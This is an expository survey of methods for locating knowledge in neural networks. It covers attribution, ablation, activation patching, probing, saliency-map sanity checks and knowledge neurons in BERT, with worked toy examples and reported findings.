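# Attribution, Ablation and Probing: Methods for Locating Knowledge in Neural Networks

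## What it means to locate knowledge in a network

Locating knowledge in a neural network means finding the parts of the network that hold a particular piece of information, such as the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Engineers have to search for this information because nobody writes it into the network by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, so engineers can build a network that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" without knowing where inside it the answer comes from. Anyone trying to correct an outdated fact or remove private data would want to know this.

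The question is about as old as modern training methods. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a history and survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, describes how David Rumelhart and colleagues, who popularised the standard training algorithm, approached it in 1986. Their networks were small enough that they could inspect every number and compare the learned rules with human intuition. Larger networks made that impossible. In the early 2010s researchers relied on fast methods that showed which pixels mattered to an image classifier or what a neuron responded to. Around 2017 to 2019 they trained small classifiers on the insides of language models to see what information was there. They also began to change the insides of networks and observe the effect on the output, a practice that became much more common after 2020. All these methods remain in use, and they often give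 different answers for the same network, partly because they measure different things.

### The parts of a network

A network's adjustable numbers are its *weights*. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's *activation* for those inputs. Neurons that work side by side form a *layer*, whose activations feed the next layer, and everything between the network's input and output is *hidden*.

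After training, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. So a fact the network has learnt must be in the weights somehow, since nothing else persists between prompts. The activations show whether and how the network uses that fact on a particular prompt.

The *gradient* of the output with respect to a quantity inside the network is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly.

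Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. The picture of a transformer as a set of components that all read from one shared stream and add to it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two steps. If r is the stream that enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

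r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and passes r″ on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, draw out the consequence: the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore split it into contributions from separate components. It also means that information can stay in the stream long after the layer that put it there.

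The attention step consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. At each token position, a head computes how well that position matches other positions and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current stream. The *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each of them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's original length. In a language model, "neuron" usually means one entry in that longer list. Roughly speaking, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads carry information between tokens and MLP layers process it within one. Barez and colleagues add that MLP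 layers often retrieve facts, which is why searches for facts tend to begin there.

Here, a *unit* is any part of a network to which somebody might assign knowledge: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of activations treated as a single quantity. Single neurons are a natural place to look inside an MLP layer, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such structure to set single coordinates apart from combinations of them. We include directions because a piece of information may well lie along one of these combinations.

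Researchers have to guess which kind of unit to examine, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating that guess as a hypothesis. It cites a warning from neuroscience, where experimenters excluded the cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded selectively on their own and could still recover details of a task from the joint activity of many other cells. A search confined to selective cells would have missed the information in the rest.

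### Encoded, used, editable

Saying that knowledge is located at a place in a network can mean three things. The knowledge is *encoded* there if someone can recover it from the activations at that place, using a stated kind of readout, better than suitable controls allow. It is *used* there if changing the information at that place changes the network's output in the predicted way. For example, replacing the information that identifies the Colosseum with the information that identifies the Louvre should change the output from "Rome" to "Paris". The knowledge is *editable* there if changing the weights at that place changes it without affecting the model's other knowledge. After such an edit, the model might place the Colosseum in Paris but still give the same answers about the Louvre and everything else. Roughly the same three meanings are also called representational, causal and editable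 localisation.

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Activations can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which an earlier step needed but no later step uses. Hu and colleagues cite similar evidence from human vision, where experimenters could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

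The layers where a network uses a fact can also differ from the layers where the fact is best edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where causal tracing, a patching method, located a fact with the layers where changing the weights best overwrote it, and found that the tracing results gave no guidance about where to edit. Later evidence is more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made the same comparison in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where the tracing scores had dropped. Two other ways of locating the fact agreed with causal tracing in both models, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. An important activation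 therefore sometimes indicates which weights to change, but researchers have to test the edit to know whether it does.

### The tools

*Attribution* scores each input or unit by how much it contributed to an output. The scores are usually computed from gradients, either at a single point or along a path from a reference value, as in integrated gradients. Attribution bears most directly on whether the network uses a piece of knowledge, but it measures sensitivity, and a network can be sensitive to a unit for reasons unrelated to that knowledge.

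*Feature visualisation* gives evidence about what a neuron encodes by showing what it responds to. One method collects the real examples that activate the neuron most, and another adjusts an artificial input until the neuron responds strongly.

*Ablation* switches a unit off, or replaces its activation with an uninformative value, and measures the change in output. It tests whether the network uses the unit or can do without it.

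*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is the most direct test of whether the network uses a chosen piece of information, because it changes that piece and holds the others fixed.

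*Probing* trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from a network's activations. It can show that the activations encode the property, provided that controls rule out the possibility that the probe learnt the task on its own.

Attribution, ablation and probing do not test whether knowledge can be edited. Testing that requires changing the weights and checking both the target fact and related facts.

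Ablation and patching calculate a unit's effect in the same way. The experimenter chooses a number m that summarises the output, such as the score for "Rome". The effect is m in the normal run minus m in a run where the experimenter forces the unit to another value. Mueller and colleagues call this the indirect effect. The forced value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the unit's value on a different input, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the activations on the Colosseum prompt also contain the information that the text is English and that it makes a factual statement about a location. Zeroing a unit damages the output if the unit matters for any of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt keeps the language and the kind of statement the same, so any change in the output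 must come from the landmark.

### A network with three hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the tools can disagree without any of them malfunctioning. The input x is +1 or −1, each half of the time. There are three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = x, h3 = 1

and the output is h1 × h3, which always equals x. Nothing reads h2. (Textbook neurons add their inputs and do not multiply them together, but transformers do multiply activations, for example when attention weights scale the information that a head moves.)

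We can train a separate probe to recover x from each unit. For h1 and h2, the rule "predict +1 if the activation is positive" is always correct. The activation of h3 is the same for every input, so its probe always makes the same prediction and is correct half the time, which is chance.

The output is the product h1 × h3, so its gradient with respect to h1 is h3, which is 1, and its gradient with respect to h3 is h1, which is +1 or −1. Both gradients have size 1. The gradient with respect to h2 is 0 because h2 is not in the product.

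Setting h1 or h3 to zero makes the product zero and destroys the output. Setting h2 to zero does not change the output. We can also run the network on x = +1 but give one unit the value it would have had on x = −1. For h1 that value is −1, and the output flips. For h2 it is also −1, but the output stays the same. h3 is 1 for both inputs, so replacing its value changes nothing.

| Test, with x = +1 and a normal output of +1 | h1 | h2 | h3 |
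|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for x | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Size of the gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with the unit set to zero | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Output with the unit's value from x = −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Only h1 both encodes x and passes it on to the output. h2 also encodes x, but the network does not use that encoding. The network depends on h3, which carries no information about x.

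The activations of h1 and h2 are identical on every input, so a method that only observes activations, such as a probe or visualisation, cannot distinguish them however much data it has. Gradient size and zeroing cannot distinguish h1 from h3, because the two are interchangeable in the product. Gradients can distinguish them if each gradient is multiplied by the difference between the unit's value on x = +1 and its value on x = −1. Then h1 scores 1 × 2 = 2 and h3 scores 1 × 0 = 0. These scores match the effect of the swap, which lowers the output by 2 for h1 and by 0 for h3. Both methods distinguish the units because they compare inputs with different values of x.

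A probe and an ablation together cannot show that a network uses the information in a unit, even though h1 is the only unit so far that passes both. Suppose we add a fourth unit, h4 = x + 10, and multiply the output by the sign of h4, counting the sign of zero as zero. A probe recovers x from h4 without error, because the values are 11 and 9. Zeroing h4 makes the output zero, but swapping 11 for 9 changes nothing, since both are positive. The network therefore depends on h4, and h4 encodes x, but the network does not use x there. Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, and causal role, which requires an experiment that can separate rival accounts of what the unit does.

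Editing gives yet another pattern. Changing either the weight behind h1 or the constant behind h3 from 1 to −1 makes the original three-unit network output −x, although no probe can find x in h3. The same change at h2 has no effect on the output. This test is easier than any real edit because the network has only one behaviour, so there are no others to disturb. It still shows that an edit can succeed at a place where a probe cannot read the information.

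Units like h3 exist in real models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that up to four of the roughly 40,000 activations in the hidden state they examined in the language model LLaMA2-7B were enormous, the largest about 10,000 times the median. They occurred at the start of the text and at the first full stop or line break, and hardly varied with the input. When the researchers set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set them to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Unlike h3, massive activations vary a little, and a probe might find something in that variation, but removing it barely changed accuracy on these benchmarks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same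 constancy in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the vector at the affected token keeps nearly the same direction across tasks, inputs and later layers. Units like h2 exist too. For instance, in image models trained to count, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations that a probe could read the count from but that no longer affected the answer.

Zeroing h2 in the toy network changes nothing, and the formula confirms that h2 is idle, but in a real network the same result could come from a unit with a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that switches on if either A or B is on. When both are on, corrupting just one leaves C on because of the other. Ablating them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though C depends on them entirely. The following sections run these tests on real networks, most of which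 have no formula to check the answer against.

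## Saliency maps on image classifiers

A saliency map is a picture of how strongly each part of an image influenced a classifier's output. If a network labels a photo as a junco, a small bird, the map might be bright over the bird and dark over the branch behind it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such a map. Since 2018 they have also put much work into testing which of these maps can be trusted, and for what purposes.

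### How the maps are made

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) bases its saliency maps on an analogy with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the score. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the class score S with respect to the pixels. The map's value at pixel i is therefore |∂S/∂x_i|, or the largest such value across the channels of a colour image. One backward pass computes all the gradients.

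Saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had more supervision than image labels alone.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, x_i × ∂S/∂x_i. In a linear classifier, this product is the pixel's term in the weighted sum.

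*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*. Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients one layer at a time, starting from the output. At each ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, it passes a gradient back only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients. The resulting images are cleaner, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

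*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter k produces a grid of activations, A^k, that records where the filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight α_k, and then computes

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The Grad-CAM map is coarse because the convolutional feature maps it combines are much smaller than the image. A variant, guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map to restore the detail.

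*Integrated gradients* is the work of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for images is usually all black:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Integrated gradients scores each pixel by averaging its gradient along a straight line from the black image to the photo, then multiplying that average by the change in the pixel's value.

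### Saturation and the baseline

This procedure is meant to deal with saturation, where the gradient can be close to zero at an input that matters a great deal because the output has already levelled off.

Take f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), with x going from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993, and nothing but x could have caused the rise. The gradient is 5 exp(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input also gives 0.034. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives

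(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 5 exp(−5α) dα = 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. In this example, the gradients at the midpoints of 20 equal steps average 0.991. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradients.

Integrated gradients always recovers the full change, however many inputs there are. This property is called *completeness*:

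Σ_i IG_i(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the same x = 1 gets a score of exp(−2.5) − exp(−5) = 0.075. Because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

Completeness also does not determine how to divide the credit between inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. Another complete method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. This gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

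The value 0.034 is also correct as a measure of what a small change to x would do at its current value.

### The randomisation tests

The formula for a saliency map does not show whether the map reflects anything the network learnt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by destroying what networks had learnt and checking whether the maps changed. They used Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and two smaller designs (a convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron). They trained each of the smaller designs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

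The first test replaced learnt weights with random ones. In the main version, the researchers started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. If a saliency map hardly changes after the weights are randomised, it contains little information about them.

In the second test, which used the smaller networks, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

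| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed: maps changed substantially in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | Passed: maps changed in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Failed: maps barely changed when the weights were random |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Mixed: signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

In the mixed cases, the junco was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The pixels' ranking by absolute value also stayed roughly the same, but with signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, since an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. They also showed that an ordinary edge detector,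 which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. A map that outlines the bird is therefore poor evidence that the network's output depended on the bird.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) helps explain why guided backpropagation maps depend so little on a network's weights. It proves that in a random network with one sufficiently large hidden layer, the map is approximately the input image itself. A neuron is active only if its weight vector has a positive component along the image. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of active neurons, leaving out those with negative gradients, which would otherwise cancel the rest. Across many random neurons, the components perpendicular to the image average out, so the sum points along the image. The result also covers common forms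 of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among neurons layer by layer, working backward.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the test. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily mean that the method is flawed.

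So they built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from the whole image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both pictures for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

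Yona and Greenfeld judged this fairly informally, from example maps, but the finding fits the proof by Zheng and colleagues. If guided backpropagation on a random network roughly reproduces the image, the random and trained networks' maps will be similar when the trained network uses the whole image, but will differ when it has learnt to ignore half of it. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a method for explaining models must respond to the model, but worried that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

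Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a disagreement between two tests of saliency maps. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that a map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, but the randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below both.

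They found two reasons. One is that the test gives noisy maps good scores. It measures the similarity of two maps partly by their covariance, which is about zero for two maps of pure noise, so a method that ignored the network and output noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise.

The other reason is that randomising weights can preserve more of a network's computation than one might expect. If the lower layers are intact and do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising a single layer can leave the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. In both cases, a faithful map should stay partly the same.

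Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also admitted that blurring produces images unlike those the network trained on. The original failure on Inception v3 still matters, because someone debugging that network with guided backpropagation would have seen much the same map if the network had never been trained.

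### What completeness cannot deliver

Many users trusted integrated gradients because of its attractive mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that this trust is misplaced for some common questions about how the model behaves near the current input. These include whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and whether the feature affects the output at all.

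The theorem applies to methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, as does SHAP, a popular method that builds on averaging over orders of features. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image nearly always does.
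- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then for every possible decision rule,

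specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule can promise to beat it.

Three functions of one input show how this happens. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0:

a(x) = x

b(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x

c(x) = 1 − x up to x = 0.5, then x

With a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0, which is 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Integrated gradients therefore gives a and b the same attribution, although near x = 1 the output of a rises and that of b falls. It gives a and c different attributions, although they are identical near x = 1. The plain gradients at x = 1 are 1, −1 and 1, which is correct in each case. Integrated gradients goes wrong because it also counts how the function changes between the baseline and x = 1.

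This is a worst-case theorem, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on its counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and asked both questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is discouraging, although the features were single pixels, and people usually read saliency maps by region.

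Despite the theorem, most methods work on a linear model, and for a small enough change, the gradient identifies with certainty whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Anyone who can run the model can also change a feature and observe the output. If the output can change no faster than the input, five random trials are enough to test whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By the paper's formula, they detect the effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 for ten features.

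Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The problem is that a method can have these properties without answering the questions people ask. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of the kind the survey describes. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in different orders, and no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once.

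### A cheap local measure

The plain gradient's main advantages are that it takes little compute and has an exact meaning. Testing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network, whereas the gradient estimates the effect of a small change to each pixel with a single forward and backward pass. It is a sensible way to choose which regions to test properly, provided those tests are then run. Researchers use the same approximation in language models to estimate the effects of activation patching quickly.

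Recent evidence on the more elaborate maps is mixed, partly because the measures of quality disagree. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many methods on VGG16, an older image classifier, and included a map of random scores. A selection of the results follows. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object. The other two measures track the classifier's output as pixels are changed in order of their scores. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

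| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.883 | 3.276 | 2.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.797 | 4.838 | 1.851 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.827 | 5.955 | 1.245 |
| Random scores | 0.458 | 3.570 | 1.585 |

Integrated gradients performs better than random scores on pixel flipping but worse on selectivity. Guided backpropagation does well on all the tests, partly because the layer was chosen to suit it. Its score in the pointing game is hard to interpret, since a method that tends to reproduce the image may highlight the object regardless of what the network has learnt.

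The choice of method can also change which network's explanations appear most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the regions highlighted before fine-tuning overlapped with those highlighted afterward. InceptionV3 was the most stable under LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last under both methods.

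Test results are harder to dispute when the correct answer is known. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested saliency methods on artificial datasets in which logical rules such as AND and OR determine the class, with irrelevant inputs added. Every method analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. The datasets did not consist of photographs, but if a method fails on simple logical rules, there is no obvious reason to trust it on chest X-rays.

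### Which inputs, not where in the network

Even a perfect saliency map would show only which parts of the input the output depends on, not where in the network anything is encoded. Plain gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function from input to output, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways internally get identical maps. The toy network in the previous section had two hidden units, h1 and h2, that both copied the input, but only h1 fed the output. If we rewired the output to read h2 instead, the gradient with respect to the input would not change.

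Grad-CAM also shows positions in the image, although it uses a hidden layer to find them. The researcher chooses that layer beforehand, and the method adds up the layer's channels to produce the map.

Researchers can also take gradients with respect to parts of the network, but these gradients depend on how the weights are scaled, a problem that pixel gradients do not have. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows this with attention heads, which match positions by multiplying query and key weights. Doubling one set of weights and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the gradients of the first set and doubles those of the second. Kim rescaled heads this way in an ELECTRA language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The original and rescaled models made identical predictions. Kim then pruned from each model the 22 heads selected by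 a gradient ranking. The two selections differed in four of the 22 heads, and the pruned models reached accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

The raw gradient at a hidden neuron depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the neuron's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation cancels simple rescalings, because one grows as the other shrinks. Integrated gradients does the same for hidden neurons, since it multiplies the averaged gradient by the change in the neuron's activation.

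## Knowledge neurons: attributing a fact to hidden units

Integrated gradients can score hidden neurons as well as pixels. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used the method to look for single facts inside BERT, a language model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The version they studied has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They picked out about four neurons per fact and called these *knowledge neurons*. Researchers have disputed ever since whether such neurons store the fact or only affect the answer.

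### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that a fact might sit in a few neurons came from a way of reading MLP layers that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020. They treated the layer as a key-value memory, meaning a store that compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values whose keys match. Each neuron i has its own weights k_i in the layer's first matrix (the key) and its own weights v_i in the second (the value). If r is the residual stream, then, leaving out constants,

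a_i = f(k_i · r)

MLP(r) = Σ_i a_i v_i

where f is the non-linear function and a_i is the neuron's activation. The better the stream matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the stream. A neuron that stored the capital of Ireland would have a key that matches "Ireland" together with "capital", and a value that makes "Dublin" more likely.

These equations hold for any such layer, even one with random weights, so they are not evidence that the keys and values store facts. That evidence has to come from examining particular neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that Geva's group found keys that responded to shallow patterns a person could recognise, such as phrases that describe a period of time and end with the letter "a". The matching values shifted the probabilities of the next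 token. Dai and colleagues tried to go well beyond such patterns and find neurons for specific facts, such as the capital of Ireland.

### Scoring a neuron

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" presents each fact as a prompt with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Its data cover 27,738 facts in 34 relations (e.g. capital, place of birth), with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation. For each prompt, the method raises the activation of each MLP neuron at the position of the blank from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and adds up the gradients of the right answer's probability across the steps.

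They then filtered the neurons twice. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. For each fact, they kept only the neurons that passed this first filter on most of its phrasings, with the threshold initially set at 70%. They reasoned that changing the wording should remove neurons related to the grammar or vocabulary of one prompt and leave those related to the fact.

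The score has a simpler meaning than the method suggests. In the published formula only one neuron changes along the path, so completeness, applied to that neuron alone, gives

score of neuron i = P(normal run) − P(neuron i set to zero)

where P is the probability of the right answer. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, and 0.40 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.10. A knowledge attribution score is therefore an estimate of what an ablation would do. In practice the equality is probably rough. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which is far too short to follow 36,864 separate paths per prompt, so their software presumably raised many neurons at once.

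The paraphrase filter also cannot remove a neuron that helps with every prompt, regardless of subject, because that neuron helps with every paraphrase too. Only a comparison between different facts can identify such a neuron.

### What the neurons did in BERT

Dai and colleagues made that comparison by running the same procedure with each neuron's activation as its score. This control picks out the most active neurons instead of the most influential ones.

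| Measure | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
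| Average activation on web texts with the subject and the answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |

The changes in probability are relative. If "Dublin" starts at 0.50, suppressing the knowledge neurons typically lowers it to about 0.35, and doubling their activations typically raises it to about 0.66.

The drop in probability after zeroing the neurons is the least surprising result in the table, because the procedure selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Doubling their activations is more informative because it goes beyond the range that the attribution score covers. The low overlap between relations matters even more, because it shows that these neurons do not help with every relation.

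For each fact, Dai and colleagues collected up to ten new web texts that contained both the subject and the answer. They hid the answer and compared the neurons' responses to these texts with their responses to texts that contained only the subject. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded most to sentences that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and least to sentences that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without the word "capital". This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation, or to the words that usually express it. It is harder to tell whether they respond to Ireland in particular, because the comparison did not include sentences about the capitals of other countries.

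Dai and colleagues also changed weights. To replace an old answer t with a new one t′, they altered the value vectors of the fact's neurons:

v_i ← v_i − t + 8t′

where t and t′ stand for the two words' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded. But the control is a weak one, because a random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt, in which case its value vector hardly reaches the stream. The edit mostly writes in the new word at eight times its normal strength, and it might work at any neuron that happens to be active, whether or not the old answer was there.

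The erasure test in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" is better evidence. It sets to zero the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across the facts of one relation. When this was done for place of birth, the model's perplexity, which rises as the right words become less probable, went up by 106.6% on that relation and 1.1% on all others. For work location, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. Neurons with a general role in prediction could not produce such a gap, so something about these relations depends on a small set of neurons.

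*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) further supports the approach. They used gradient attribution to trace whole computations through MLP neurons, found small sets of neurons that encode intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and used those neurons to steer the model. An intermediate step is easier to test than an isolated fact, because changing it should change everything computed from it.

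### The same procedure finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied Dai's procedure to grammar rather than to facts about the world. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for the correct choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those".

The search identified one neuron for 93% of the combinations of "this" with a noun and 75% of those with "that". It identified another for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither neuron was identified for the opposite grammatical number. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and made most of the singular words tested more likely.

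The effect resembled the grammatical rule for plurals but did not follow it exactly. "Scattered" also became less likely, although it is only more common with plural nouns, and English also allows phrases like "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that such patterns are not knowledge of either grammar or facts.

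The finding weakens one argument for Dai's claim. Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in the top layers and noted that this agreed with earlier work on where BERT handles meaning, but the grammatical neurons were in the top layers as well. One possible reason is that few layers separate a neuron near the output from the answer, so its effect on the answer is easy to see whatever the neuron does. The finding does not refute the claim by itself, because a network could store grammar in neurons next to those that store facts.

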